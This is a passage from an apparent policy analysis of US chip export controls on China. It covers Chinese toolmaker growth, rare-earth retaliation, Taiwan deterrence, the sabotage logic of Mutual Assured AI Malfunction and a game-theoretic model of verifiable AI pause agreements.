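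This is probably the best evidence that the controls sped up indigenization, but the growth of individual toolmakers fits that claim less well. China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026) says that AMEC, a leading maker of etching tools, has increased its sales by an average of more than 35 percent a year since 2012. In 2025 they grew by more than 30 percent. These figures show no jump after 2022, although sustaining such a rate gets harder as a company grows.

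Naura, China's largest toolmaker, has grown by about 43 percent a year since 2020. Sales of domestic tools would have to rise by more than 50 percent a year for their share of purchases to go from 10 to 35 percent in three years, even if the market did not grow. Either smaller companies grew much faster than these two, or the association's figures overstate the change. In March 2026 the heads of several large Chinese chip companies, including Naura, called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak."

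The American decision to allow H200 sales partially tested whether loosening the controls would slow China's shift to its own chips. Buyers did not return in large numbers. Beijing was already promoting Chinese alternatives and, according to The Cipher Brief, reportedly discouraged state-linked companies from buying the H200. FDD had predicted that Beijing would buy American chips only as long as it needed them. If anything, that seems to understate Beijing's reluctance, because it held back purchases while Chinese chips were still scarce. But Huang can reply that Nvidia had nine-tenths of the market before the controls, and that the damage they did to China's trust is hard to undo. The episode is therefore good evidence that relaxing the controls in 2026 does not restore China's dependence on American chips, but it does little to show that this dependence would have ended if the controls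 had never been imposed.

### Evidence from comparing companies

Trends alone don't show how much of this growth the controls caused, so economists prefer to compare companies that a policy affected with similar ones that it did not. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, makes this comparison for American suppliers. Suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover. The report found no sign that the suppliers replaced these customers with others in the United States or friendly countries. The affected suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, bank borrowing and employment fell.

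The study supports the first step in Huang's argument, because the controls left more Chinese companies looking for new suppliers than the US government had targeted. It doesn't track whether those companies found a Chinese supplier, found one elsewhere, such as Japan, or went without. The study also covers controls on many kinds of technology, and American toolmakers, which quickly made up for their lost Chinese sales, did far better than its average supplier.

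A direct test would instead track the output, patents and yields of Chinese toolmakers, comparing those whose foreign competitors can no longer sell to China with those whose competitors still can. Researchers would need to adjust for Washington's choice to restrict the most difficult technologies, in which Chinese companies would progress slowly even without controls. Otherwise, the low Chinese share in lithography would look like proof that controls prevent China from developing its own tools.

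LogicFolding relies on hybrid bonding, which joins two layers of silicon through tiny copper contacts. Most of the tools for this are outside the controls, so they allow a rough comparison with restricted tools. Chinese companies still buy many of them from abroad. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker of one such tool, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent by the fourth quarter. Naura nevertheless introduced its own hybrid bonder in March 2026, which suggests that Chinese toolmakers will enter an important market whether or not the United States restricts it.

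### Chip controls create demand and tool controls limit supply

A ban on Nvidia's best chips sends customers to Huawei, but it doesn't increase Huawei's supply of memory or SMIC's output of good wafers. In the short run, extra demand for a product in fixed supply mainly raises its price. Popa reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent in September 2026 as memory became more expensive. Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations because chips were in short supply. Zhang cites an estimate that China accounts for 20 to 30 percent of world demand for AI chips and 6 percent of supply.

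Higher prices do help Chinese companies expand later by bringing in money, and guaranteed customers make it safer to build a factory. Not all of that money comes from the controls, though. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was seven times its level a year earlier, largely because of new capacity and a worldwide shortage of ordinary memory.

Chip controls may help Huawei most with software. Its programming platform, CANN, is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not finish a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. But every such attempt exposes faults that Huawei can fix. Epoch AI expects export controls to push more work onto Ascend chips and thinks this could start a cycle of use and improvement like the one that helped Nvidia. Huang's argument is strongest for software, because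 chip controls bring Huawei more users and tool controls don't stop it from improving CANN, which requires no EUV machines.

Controls on manufacturing hold back Chinese chip companies even when they have customers waiting. In 2022 the Chinese designer Biren announced the BR100, which on paper was slightly faster than the H100 at 16-bit calculations. Biren relied on TSMC to make the chip, and US restrictions on TSMC kept it from going on sale. The memory controls of December 2024 have had a similar effect on Huawei. With open trade in HBM, Huawei could have put Korean memory in its 750,000 950PRs. Chinese designers would then have sold more and better chips, and CXMT would have had less reason to hurry. The effect of the controls therefore depends on the part of the industry. They have helped Chinese toolmakers and memory makers find customers, but for now they have held back the companies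 that design AI chips.

Controls on chipmaking tools have the same two effects one step further up the supply chain. They deprive SMIC of good machines, but they also give Naura and AMEC customers, just as chip controls give Huawei customers. Tool controls would undermine themselves if this quickly led to good Chinese tools. So far the effect is large in etching and deposition but small in lithography, which requires light sources, mirrors and lenses that only a few companies can make. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy institute, told The Cipher Brief that Huawei founder Ren Zhengfei's goal of 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2028 might be achievable for older chips and packaging, but not for advanced AI chips. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security expects China to build a fully domestic AI chip industry eventually and considers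 tool controls the most important way to delay it.

Chip controls are therefore most likely to backfire when tools remain easy to buy, as they roughly were in the first two years. In 2024 China spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment, and 41 percent of ASML's system sales went there. By the second quarter of 2026 China's share of those sales had fallen to 14 percent. But the machines that arrived earlier still work and produce nearly all of China's advanced chips.

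### Satellites and supercomputers

Critics often compare the chip controls to American controls on satellites. In 1999 the United States moved commercial satellites onto its list of munitions, after investigations into whether American satellite makers had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign buyers then needed the State Department's approval even for a satellite with only a few American parts. The European company now called Thales Alenia Space began selling satellites with no American parts, and China launched several of them. The American share of global commercial satellite manufacturing fell from around two-thirds to well under half within a decade, though the end of the telecommunications boom and better European products also played a part. In 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites back to a less restrictive list but still barred their export to China.

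The satellite controls mainly show that export controls can shift sales to competitors in friendly countries. European companies could already build satellites nearly as good as American ones, so they took sales from American companies within a few years. Chinese customers have no comparable replacement for Nvidia, TSMC or ASML, and both TSMC and ASML are under controls themselves. The satellite comparison fits some chipmaking tools better. Epoch AI notes that Lam Research faces export controls on a machine for etching the deep holes that connect stacked chips, while its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron does not. Lam could therefore lose its sales to China without the controls keeping such machines out of the country.

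A better precedent for Huawei comes from supercomputing. In 2015 the US government refused to let Intel sell processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that was then the fastest in the world. In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which was nearly three times as fast and used only Chinese-designed processors. The ban may have raised the project's priority or budget, but it didn't create the project. The Sunway line was about ten years old by then, and engineers cannot design such a processor and build a supercomputer around it in the 14 months between the ban and the unveiling. Many people still concluded that the ban had backfired.

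Sunway TaihuLight needed about 41,000 processors, which a government can pay for at almost any price and yield. Chinese companies kept buying Intel's processors for nearly everything else. Huawei has to supply millions of chips to companies that compete on cost, and most of the chips its factories make must work. The supercomputer is a better precedent for a Chinese weapons laboratory, which could manage with tens of thousands of expensive domestic chips, than for ByteDance or Alibaba.

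## Retaliation and the risk of escalation

Besides building its own chips, China can respond to the controls by withholding goods that American companies cannot easily buy elsewhere. It has done this several times since 2023, mostly with minerals, and critics blame the controls for the damage. That is fair only when a chip control prompted the Chinese measure. The controls have overlapped with a trade war, and China has also retaliated against tariffs, blacklists and telecommunications rules.

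### What set off each Chinese measure

| Date | Chinese measure | Action just before it | Likely trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licenses for exports of gallium and germanium | Dutch controls on DUV machines, three days earlier | Chip controls |
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | US memory and tool controls, one day earlier | Chip controls |
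| April 2025 | Licenses for exports of seven rare earths | US tariffs on nearly all imports, two days earlier | Tariffs |
| October 2025 | Controls on five more rare earths and on foreign goods containing Chinese ones | Extension of the US Entity List to subsidiaries, ten days earlier | A blacklist covering many industries |
| August 2026 | Tighter controls on drones and their parts, and other measures | Restrictions by the US telecommunications regulator | Telecommunications rules |
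| November 2026 | Threats, but no new restrictions by early December | US rule on overseas data centers, one day earlier | Chip controls |

Why China announced export licenses for gallium and germanium in July 2023 is partly a guess. Chinese officials cited national security and said they had no particular country in mind. Both metals are used in radar, fiber-optic equipment and some specialized chips. But six weeks earlier, China had barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips, and in October it announced licenses for graphite three days after BIS tightened its chip rules. The December 2024 ban was much more clearly retaliation, since it named the United States and came the day after the memory controls.

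China imposed the far more damaging rare-earth license requirements of April 2025 in response to US tariffs, not chip controls. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and two of the seven on the April list, dysprosium and terbium, keep magnets strong at high temperatures. Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 only after China had announced the requirements. It then used chip controls to put pressure on China in the same dispute. In May it halted sales of chip-design software to China because it thought Beijing was issuing rare-earth licenses too slowly, and it lifted that ban in July.

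The October 2025 measures are harder to classify. The American ownership rule that preceded them was an export control, but it affected blacklisted companies' subsidiaries in every industry. Beijing may also have wanted leverage before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi. Its new rules applied to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares this reach to the one the United States has long claimed over semiconductors. The chip controls probably did not cause the October measures, but they gave China a model to copy.

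Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025, and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls until November 10, 2026, and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until November 27, but it kept the April licensing system. The United States paused the ownership rule and cut tariffs.

The truce did not end other disputes. In July 2026 Beijing accused Washington of ignoring the goodwill between the two presidents by blacklisting more than 60 Chinese companies (Seth, *China accuses US of ignoring Trump, Xi rapport and targeting Chinese firms*, 2026). In August Beijing tightened controls on drones, began a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American organizations on a countermeasure list. The commerce ministry blamed the US telecommunications regulator and called China's response "overall restrained" (China Daily, *China hits back at US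 with countermeasures*, 2026).

### What happened when the truce ran out

On November 9, 2026, the day before the main suspension was to end, China extended it to January 10, 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes the extension as part of a broader pause in tariffs and countermeasures while the two governments negotiated a lasting trade deal. China also extended relief for 11 American companies on its "unreliable entity" list by two months. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) connects this relief to trade talks held in September.

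BIS released the data-center rule a week later. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes an unwritten bargain behind the truce, under which Washington would hold off on new technology controls and Beijing would keep critical minerals flowing. Each side could accuse the other of breaking it, because Washington had now issued a new rule and American officials were already complaining about slow shipments of magnets. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

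Beijing extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to January 27, 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). It could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension expire on November 27.

This restraint may not last. Both suspensions now end before February 17, when the rule's transition period for existing data centers ends. Beijing can therefore see how BIS treats the first applications before deciding what to do. The rule is also milder than a complete ban, and Stan notes that Chinese companies can still rent computing power inside the United States.

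The damage from China's retaliation against the chip controls themselves appears fairly low so far. The controls led to the Micron ban and to restrictions on gallium, germanium, antimony and probably graphite. Not all the damage from China's rare-earth controls should be added to this total, because China might have imposed them even if BIS had never restricted chips. But China now has a tested system for withholding rare earths, and it can use that system to retaliate against the next chip control, regardless of the system's original purpose.

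### Who can hurt whom

China's retaliation against chip controls did little to change American policy. Six weeks after China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, the broadest chip control yet. The US Geological Survey had estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about 0.01 percent of annual output. Reuters found in 2025 that, despite the ban, unusually large amounts of antimony were reaching American buyers through Thailand and Mexico.

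Rare earths were different. Ford stopped production at a Chicago factory for a week in May 2025 because it was short of rare earth magnets. By the end of the year, Washington had restored sales of design software, promised licenses for the H20 and suspended the ownership rule. These were trades, since China also made concessions, and the Trump administration was more willing than its predecessor to bargain over technology. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the H20 decision to magnets.

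China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths. AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned that if the suspended controls returned, they could halt production of everything from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reports that American chipmakers buy only a little over 5 percent of their equipment and materials from China, but that China has some 90 percent of the rare earths they need. Even the small overall share is a risk, since a factory may have to stop if it runs out of one cheap ingredient. According to RIETI's *AI Supply Chains*, however, China's mineral restrictions have not yet directly reduced chip production.

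Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. A higher figure for China is plausible because its factories assemble so much of the world's electronics. The estimate uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry. Economists can use these tables to count the chips an industry buys indirectly, such as those in the brakes and dashboards that a car factory buys. Epoch AI then used the results to model a disruption in Taiwan and an economic separation of the United States and China.

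An older estimate also shows a larger loss for China than for the United States, but with a smaller gap. A report that the Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned in 2022 suggested that a blockade of Taiwan could reduce American output by 11 percent and Chinese output by 16 percent, according to Finviz's summary of a *New York Times* article.

The balance looks different one step earlier in the supply chain, for the materials that go into microelectronics. The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* finds that China generally depends less on foreign suppliers than the United States does, and that the United States is especially exposed to exporters of processed materials, including China. This is consistent with Epoch AI's analysis, which concerns chips rather than the materials used to make them.

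Neither ratio measures how much harm a government will tolerate, and the American figure matters only if Washington is willing to use all its leverage. China can still buy the ordinary chips that most of its factories need, and a ban on those would hurt American companies and consumers who buy Chinese electronics. In 2025 China's leverage was therefore easier to use than America's, even though China would lose more if the two countries stopped trading chips altogether.

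China's leverage could shrink with use because restrictions push the target to develop alternatives, which is also why chip controls can backfire. In July 2025, three months after China's first rare-earth license requirements, the Pentagon agreed to take a stake in MP Materials, the owner of the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) considers complete self-sufficiency in chips unrealistic but argues that mineral reserves, approved second suppliers and some new factories could greatly reduce China's leverage. *Chained to China* (2025), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, says that such vulnerabilities can take years to unwind.

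Until then, the threat alone may influence American policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) predicts that concern about retaliation will help keep Washington from committing to either strict controls or open sales. If so, part of the threat's effect is invisible, because it consists of controls that the United States wanted but did not adopt.

### Whether the controls make a war over Taiwan more likely

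Ben Thompson worries about a Chinese attack on Taiwan, a much greater danger than a shortage of magnets. He thinks China's need for Taiwanese chips helps deter an attack and that the controls weaken this restraint. A war that halted production at TSMC would hurt China less, and the United States more, than it would have before the controls.

American dependence on Taiwan is the easiest part of the argument to defend. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that a conflict in Taiwan would threaten the future of the American AI industry. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that if China ends its reliance on Taiwanese manufacturing much faster than the United States does, any disruption on the island would leave the United States far more vulnerable.

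China itself still needs TSMC, though less than before. TSMC can no longer make leading AI chips for Chinese companies, but it still makes processors for their phones, computers and other products. Chinese customers provided about 11 percent of its revenue in 2024. Chinese AI also still depends on TSMC despite the restrictions. About two-thirds of the compute in ChinaTalk's count comes from foreign chips that Chinese companies imported, smuggled or rented, and TSMC made nearly all of those chips. It also made many of Huawei's dies.

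China could not protect this supply by capturing the factories, because they need spare parts, chemicals and technical help from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Bloomberg also reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced machines remotely. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a US-China war over Taiwan would cost the world economy about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of global output (Insurance Journal, 2026).

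A more pessimistic critic might answer that China would not need to capture TSMC's factories. If a war destroyed them, both countries would lose their best supplier, but China would keep Huawei and SMIC while Nvidia lost most of its production. The American advantage in new chips, now about 25 to one between Nvidia and Huawei, would fall sharply. But the United States would keep the chips it already owned, which have about seven times the computing power of China's. Destroying TSMC would therefore do little to change a race that ended within a year or two, though it could matter much more in one that lasted a decade.

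Chips probably do little to deter China from invading Taiwan. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, raise the possibility that a Dutch lithography machine could do more to prevent the next war over Taiwan than aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons. But Beijing has claimed Taiwan since 1949, 38 years before TSMC opened. Something else kept China from invading during that time, and most of the likely reasons, such as the difficulty of crossing the strait and the risk of fighting the United States, still apply.

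China's military exercises around Taiwan also follow politics much more closely than chip policy. The large exercises of August 2022 followed a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and came two months before the first chip rule. Those of May 2024 followed the inauguration of Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te. China held another large exercise in December 2025, three weeks after Trump announced the biggest relaxation of the controls and less than two weeks after Washington approved a large arms package for Taiwan.

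The case for Thompson's remedy, selling China better chips, has weakened since he proposed it. The chips raise China's stake in TSMC only if Chinese companies buy them, and Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200 in 2026. His argument is still a reason not to cut China off from TSMC completely, since the ordinary chips China buys there may do more to preserve its stake than a limited number of AI chips would.

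### Sabotage by a country that expects to lose

A government that expected to lose a decisive race might try to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, developed this idea with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It can be set out in four premises:

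1. The first country with superintelligence might dominate the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone.
2. Rivals can find out through spying that a country is getting close.
3. They can then disrupt the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, by attacking power plants or data centers.
4. They would accept the risk of retaliation to avoid the greater danger.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, because a country that expects it has less reason to try for a monopoly on superintelligence. With chip controls, the worry is that the threat fails to deter and the rival carries it out.

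A simple calculation shows when sabotage would pay. Let q be the chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage if the follower does nothing, D the harm this would do to the follower, s the share of that chance that sabotage would remove, and C the expected cost of sabotage, including retaliation. The follower gains from sabotage if

s × q × D > C

In an illustrative case, D is 100, s is 0.5 and C is 30. In an even race, each country has a 50 percent chance of losing, so sabotage is worth 25 to each, which is less than C, and both hold back. If a chip control raises China's chance of losing to 70 percent, sabotage is worth 35 to Beijing, which is more than C, and becomes attractive.

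The assumptions that make a control effective also make this danger greater. If compute sets the pace, the control raises q considerably, and data centers are worthwhile targets, which raises s. If a lead lasts, D is large. If China needs many years to replace American chips, Beijing cannot solve the problem by waiting, and if powerful AI is near, it has to act soon. If leads fade quickly, D might be 20 instead of 100. Sabotage would then be worth only 7, even at the higher chance of losing, but the control would also achieve little.

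Seeking the "durable advantage" that Amodei argues for therefore carries more of this risk than seeking a few months' delay. Rhodium Group considers the fundamental question to be whether AI that builds its own successors will give the leader a decisive advantage or change the race gradually. Someone who expects a decisive advantage has more reason both to want controls and to worry about how Beijing will react to them.

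However, a control can also remove one potential attacker while giving the other a stronger motive. If sabotage cost 20 instead of 30, both countries would gain from it in an even race, but at 70 to 30 only China would, because sabotage would be worth just 15 to the United States. A control may also make an attack harder, since a country with fewer chips can run fewer AI hackers, both to attack and to defend itself against a response.

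Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still favor chip controls. They compare advanced chips to the material in nuclear weapons and want governments to track them and stop smuggling, partly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. They also want the United States to make more AI chips at home in case it loses access to Taiwan. These policies are consistent with their theory as long as the controls do not support an attempt at a monopoly, but using the controls to gain the largest possible lead fits the theory poorly.

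Sabotage might also fail. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed only modest training runs, and a company that lost one data center could restart such a run elsewhere from a saved copy. To slow American AI for long, an attacker would have to damage the computers that several companies use for research, all at once and without being sure which company was ahead.

The consequences of an attack depend greatly on its form. A government might hope to deny a cyberattack on a training run, but it could hardly deny a missile strike on Tennessee. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Before China's first nuclear test in 1964, American officials studied an attack on its nuclear program, but President Johnson decided against it. Rendall and colleagues have good reason to doubt that one nuclear power would go to war with another over AI research,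 although covert sabotage is easier to imagine.

No public evidence connects any military action or sabotage by China to the chip controls. China does have hackers who could attempt sabotage. In February 2024 American security agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, in preparation for disrupting them during a crisis. Those intrusions began well before the October 2022 controls. The lack of known attacks on AI projects is weaker evidence than the lack of military action, because a saboteur would try to make the damage look like an ordinary fault. This evidence also comes from years when the controls probably added no more than a few months to China's lag, so Beijing has not yet faced the kind of loss the theory describes.

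## Whether the controls help or hinder agreements on AI

A government that fears losing the AI race can also try to negotiate limits on it. Chip controls could plausibly make those negotiations either harder or easier.

The case that the controls hinder agreements begins with what Rendall and colleagues call a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make its rival feel less safe. If Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold China down, it has little reason to discuss AI safety with the government that imposed them. The controls also encourage Chinese companies to smuggle chips or buy them at home, and inspectors would find those chips hard to count.

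Optimists argue that export controls can help agreements on AI in two ways. First, a country that restricts chips can offer to relax the restriction in return for cooperation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a treaty based on this offer, in which countries would let an international agency monitor their AI developers, and only those that complied could import the best chips. Second, a country with fewer chips needs longer to gain anything from a secret AI program, which gives its rival more time to discover the program and respond.

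### An agreement that holds only while cheating is slow

Gan modelled the argument about time as a game between two countries, a leader and a follower. Both agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months, to continue safety research and to pay for monitoring. Either can then secretly break the agreement. The payoffs are the same for both countries.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
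| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race. Without monitoring, however, each does better by advancing whatever the other does, so they race.

Let m be the average number of times a month that monitors would discover a secret program. The response window, w, is the number of months a country has to act before a cheating rival gains the advantage. Monitors discover the program in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then resumes development, and the cheat gets only the 1.0 of an open race. Cheating does not pay if

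2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5, which means m ≥ 0.383/w

Here, each country values undiscovered cheating 2.2 more than a race, and cooperation 1.5 more than a race. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will give up more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m cannot exceed about 0.056. An agreement is possible only if monitoring within that limit can deter cheating, which with these numbers requires a response window of at least 6.9 months.

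In Gan's catch-up model, a follower that cheats on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later catches up faster. It needs 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. From month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries would pay.

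A follower that starts closer to parity in compute needs less time to catch up. With as much compute as the leader and the same six-month lag, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring (12/4.4). At the assumed cost of monitoring, the two countries would never reach an agreement, though they could if monitoring cost half as much.

All the payoffs in Gan's model are assumptions. Gan sets the value of survival at 1 and the value of controlling the outcome at 4, which the countries split equally in a race, and says there is no evidence to guide either choice. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. With the much higher risks from Gan's catch-up scenario, an agreement would hold only between months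 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, so its threat to respond does not deter cheating.

Deterrence in the game is also weaker than it sounds. At the lowest effective level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still have a 68 percent chance of getting away with it. Cutting that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about three and a half times the monitoring that either country would pay for.

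### What chip controls would change in the game

In Gan's example, the follower's compute doubles every six months, so halving it sets a secret program back by six months. By the model's equations, the agreement would then hold until about month 25 instead of month 19. If the follower were instead sold enough chips to quadruple its compute, the agreement would hold only until about month 7. These large changes support the case for controls.

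However, the controls give only Washington more time to respond to cheating. Beijing would also need time to respond to American cheating, and Gan holds that time constant at 12 months in the main example. If Beijing's time instead shrinks as American compute grows, and an American program gains a decisive advantage after the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement holds only until month 12.4. Taking chips away from China would not extend the agreement.

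A larger lead could also make the follower less willing to cooperate. If everyone expects the leader to get 55 percent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from an agreement that locks in its weaker position, and it is more tempted to cheat. Cooperation then ends at month 10.8. If a chip control both halved the follower's compute and caused this shift, the agreement would end at about month 17, slightly earlier than with no control. Gan notes that the two effects would work against each other but does not connect them in the model. The game is therefore a reason to think that controls could help an agreement, but it does not establish that they would.

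### Chips that inspectors cannot find

Gan holds the cost of monitoring constant, but the controls may raise it. If halving the follower's compute also made monitoring a little over 20 percent more expensive, the extra cost would cancel all six months gained.

We can only guess how much the controls have raised that cost, but the number of smuggled chips gives some indication. Sellers have records of the chips that China imported legally, and the owners of data centers abroad know what their Chinese customers rent. Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI estimates that they amount to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents, a range too wide for inspectors to tell whether a Chinese declaration was complete. Without the controls, hardly anyone would have had a reason to smuggle chips.

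A secret program might not need many of these chips. Gan's follower does as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. If the leader is the whole United States, which has roughly 14 million H100e, that share is about 240,000 H100e, around half of ChinaTalk's central estimate of the compute smuggled into China. Running them would take about 340 megawatts. Satellite images would probably reveal a single site of that size, as they did at Horinger, but 30 smaller sites would be much harder to tell apart from ordinary data centers.

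Other controls make chips easier to count. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list each have between six and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could start from the records of the few companies in the AI supply chain. Tool and memory controls help keep the industry concentrated by limiting what Chinese factories can make. But controls on finished chips send customers to Huawei and its competitors, whose records are in China. The November 2026 rule could make chips easier or harder to count. BIS will learn from license applications which Chinese companies use which data centers, but the companies it turns down may switch to chips it knows nothing about.

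Beijing may also distrust the technology that inspectors would use. Belfield's plan begins with a chip registry and random audits, then adds security features to the chips themselves. American lawmakers have proposed similar features to catch smugglers. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorized locations. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the bill as moving through Congress. In July 2025, while lawmakers were promoting such tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in its H20 chip. Chinese officials might accept the same features more readily from an international agency, but they first encountered them as a way to enforce American controls.

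Better algorithms would make inspection harder even without the controls. In 2024, when governments were using 10^26 operations as the threshold for extra scrutiny of a training run, Belfield expected the largest runs to grow far beyond it. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so an inspector looking only for larger runs would have missed them.

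### Talks held while the controls tightened

If the controls prevented cooperation, Beijing should have refused to talk about AI after Washington tightened them. The dates do not fit that prediction.

| US action on chips | Nearby step on AI involving both countries |
|---|---|
| October 2023: BIS closes the A800 and H800 gap | Two weeks later both countries sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety; in November Biden and Xi agree to hold AI talks |
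| December 2024: memory and tool controls | Two weeks earlier Biden and Xi agree that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| January 2026: easier review for the H200 | In May Trump and Xi agree to hold government talks on AI |
| November 2026: rule on overseas data centers | Three days later Trump and Xi discuss AI guardrails in Shenzhen |

China has suspended talks with the United States over Taiwan, but it has not publicly canceled a planned round of AI talks because of chips. It broke off climate and military talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and it suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. This is good evidence against the strongest pessimistic argument, that export controls stop talks altogether, although the controls could still have made the AI talks less productive.

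Chinese officials have complained about the controls. After the first US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, China's foreign ministry said its delegation had taken a stern position on American AI restrictions. According to Xinhua, when Trump visited Beijing two years later, he and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments. But the US trade representative said that chip controls had not come up (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

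Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September 2026, within the regular trade consultations. The same officials could therefore trade a concession on chips for one on AI safety, but a quarrel over tariffs or minerals could interrupt the safety talks. During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence". Neither government mentions chips in the passage about the dialogue.

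BIS issued its data-center rule less than two months later. China's foreign ministry said the restrictions ran "counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides," according to Xinhua. The commerce ministry made a similar complaint but also asked Washington to return to consultation, Global Times reported. The next day Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, the first time since taking power that he had met a foreign leader at the airport (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

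At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), though what those are remains unclear. After he returned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

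Beijing's friendliness could mean that the controls gave it a reason to negotiate. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that Chinese officials blame the latest restrictions on divisions within the Trump administration and see Trump himself as their best hope of stopping more. If she is right, the controls did make Beijing want to negotiate relief from export restrictions, but that doesn't show it is willing to limit AI.

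China also showed interest in AI safety without needing American pressure. At the September summit, Xi called for AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). China also signed the final declaration of an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, while the United States did not. Neither fact shows that China would accept real limits, and Stan notes that Beijing has dismissed the American industry's proposal to slow down as fearmongering.

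No agreement between the two governments so far requires inspections, limits compute or slows AI development. A country can join a dialogue or open an incident channel without much trust in its rival, so these steps are a weak test of either argument. Gan's game models a much more demanding agreement, which the two countries have not attempted.

### A simulation of the 2022 rule

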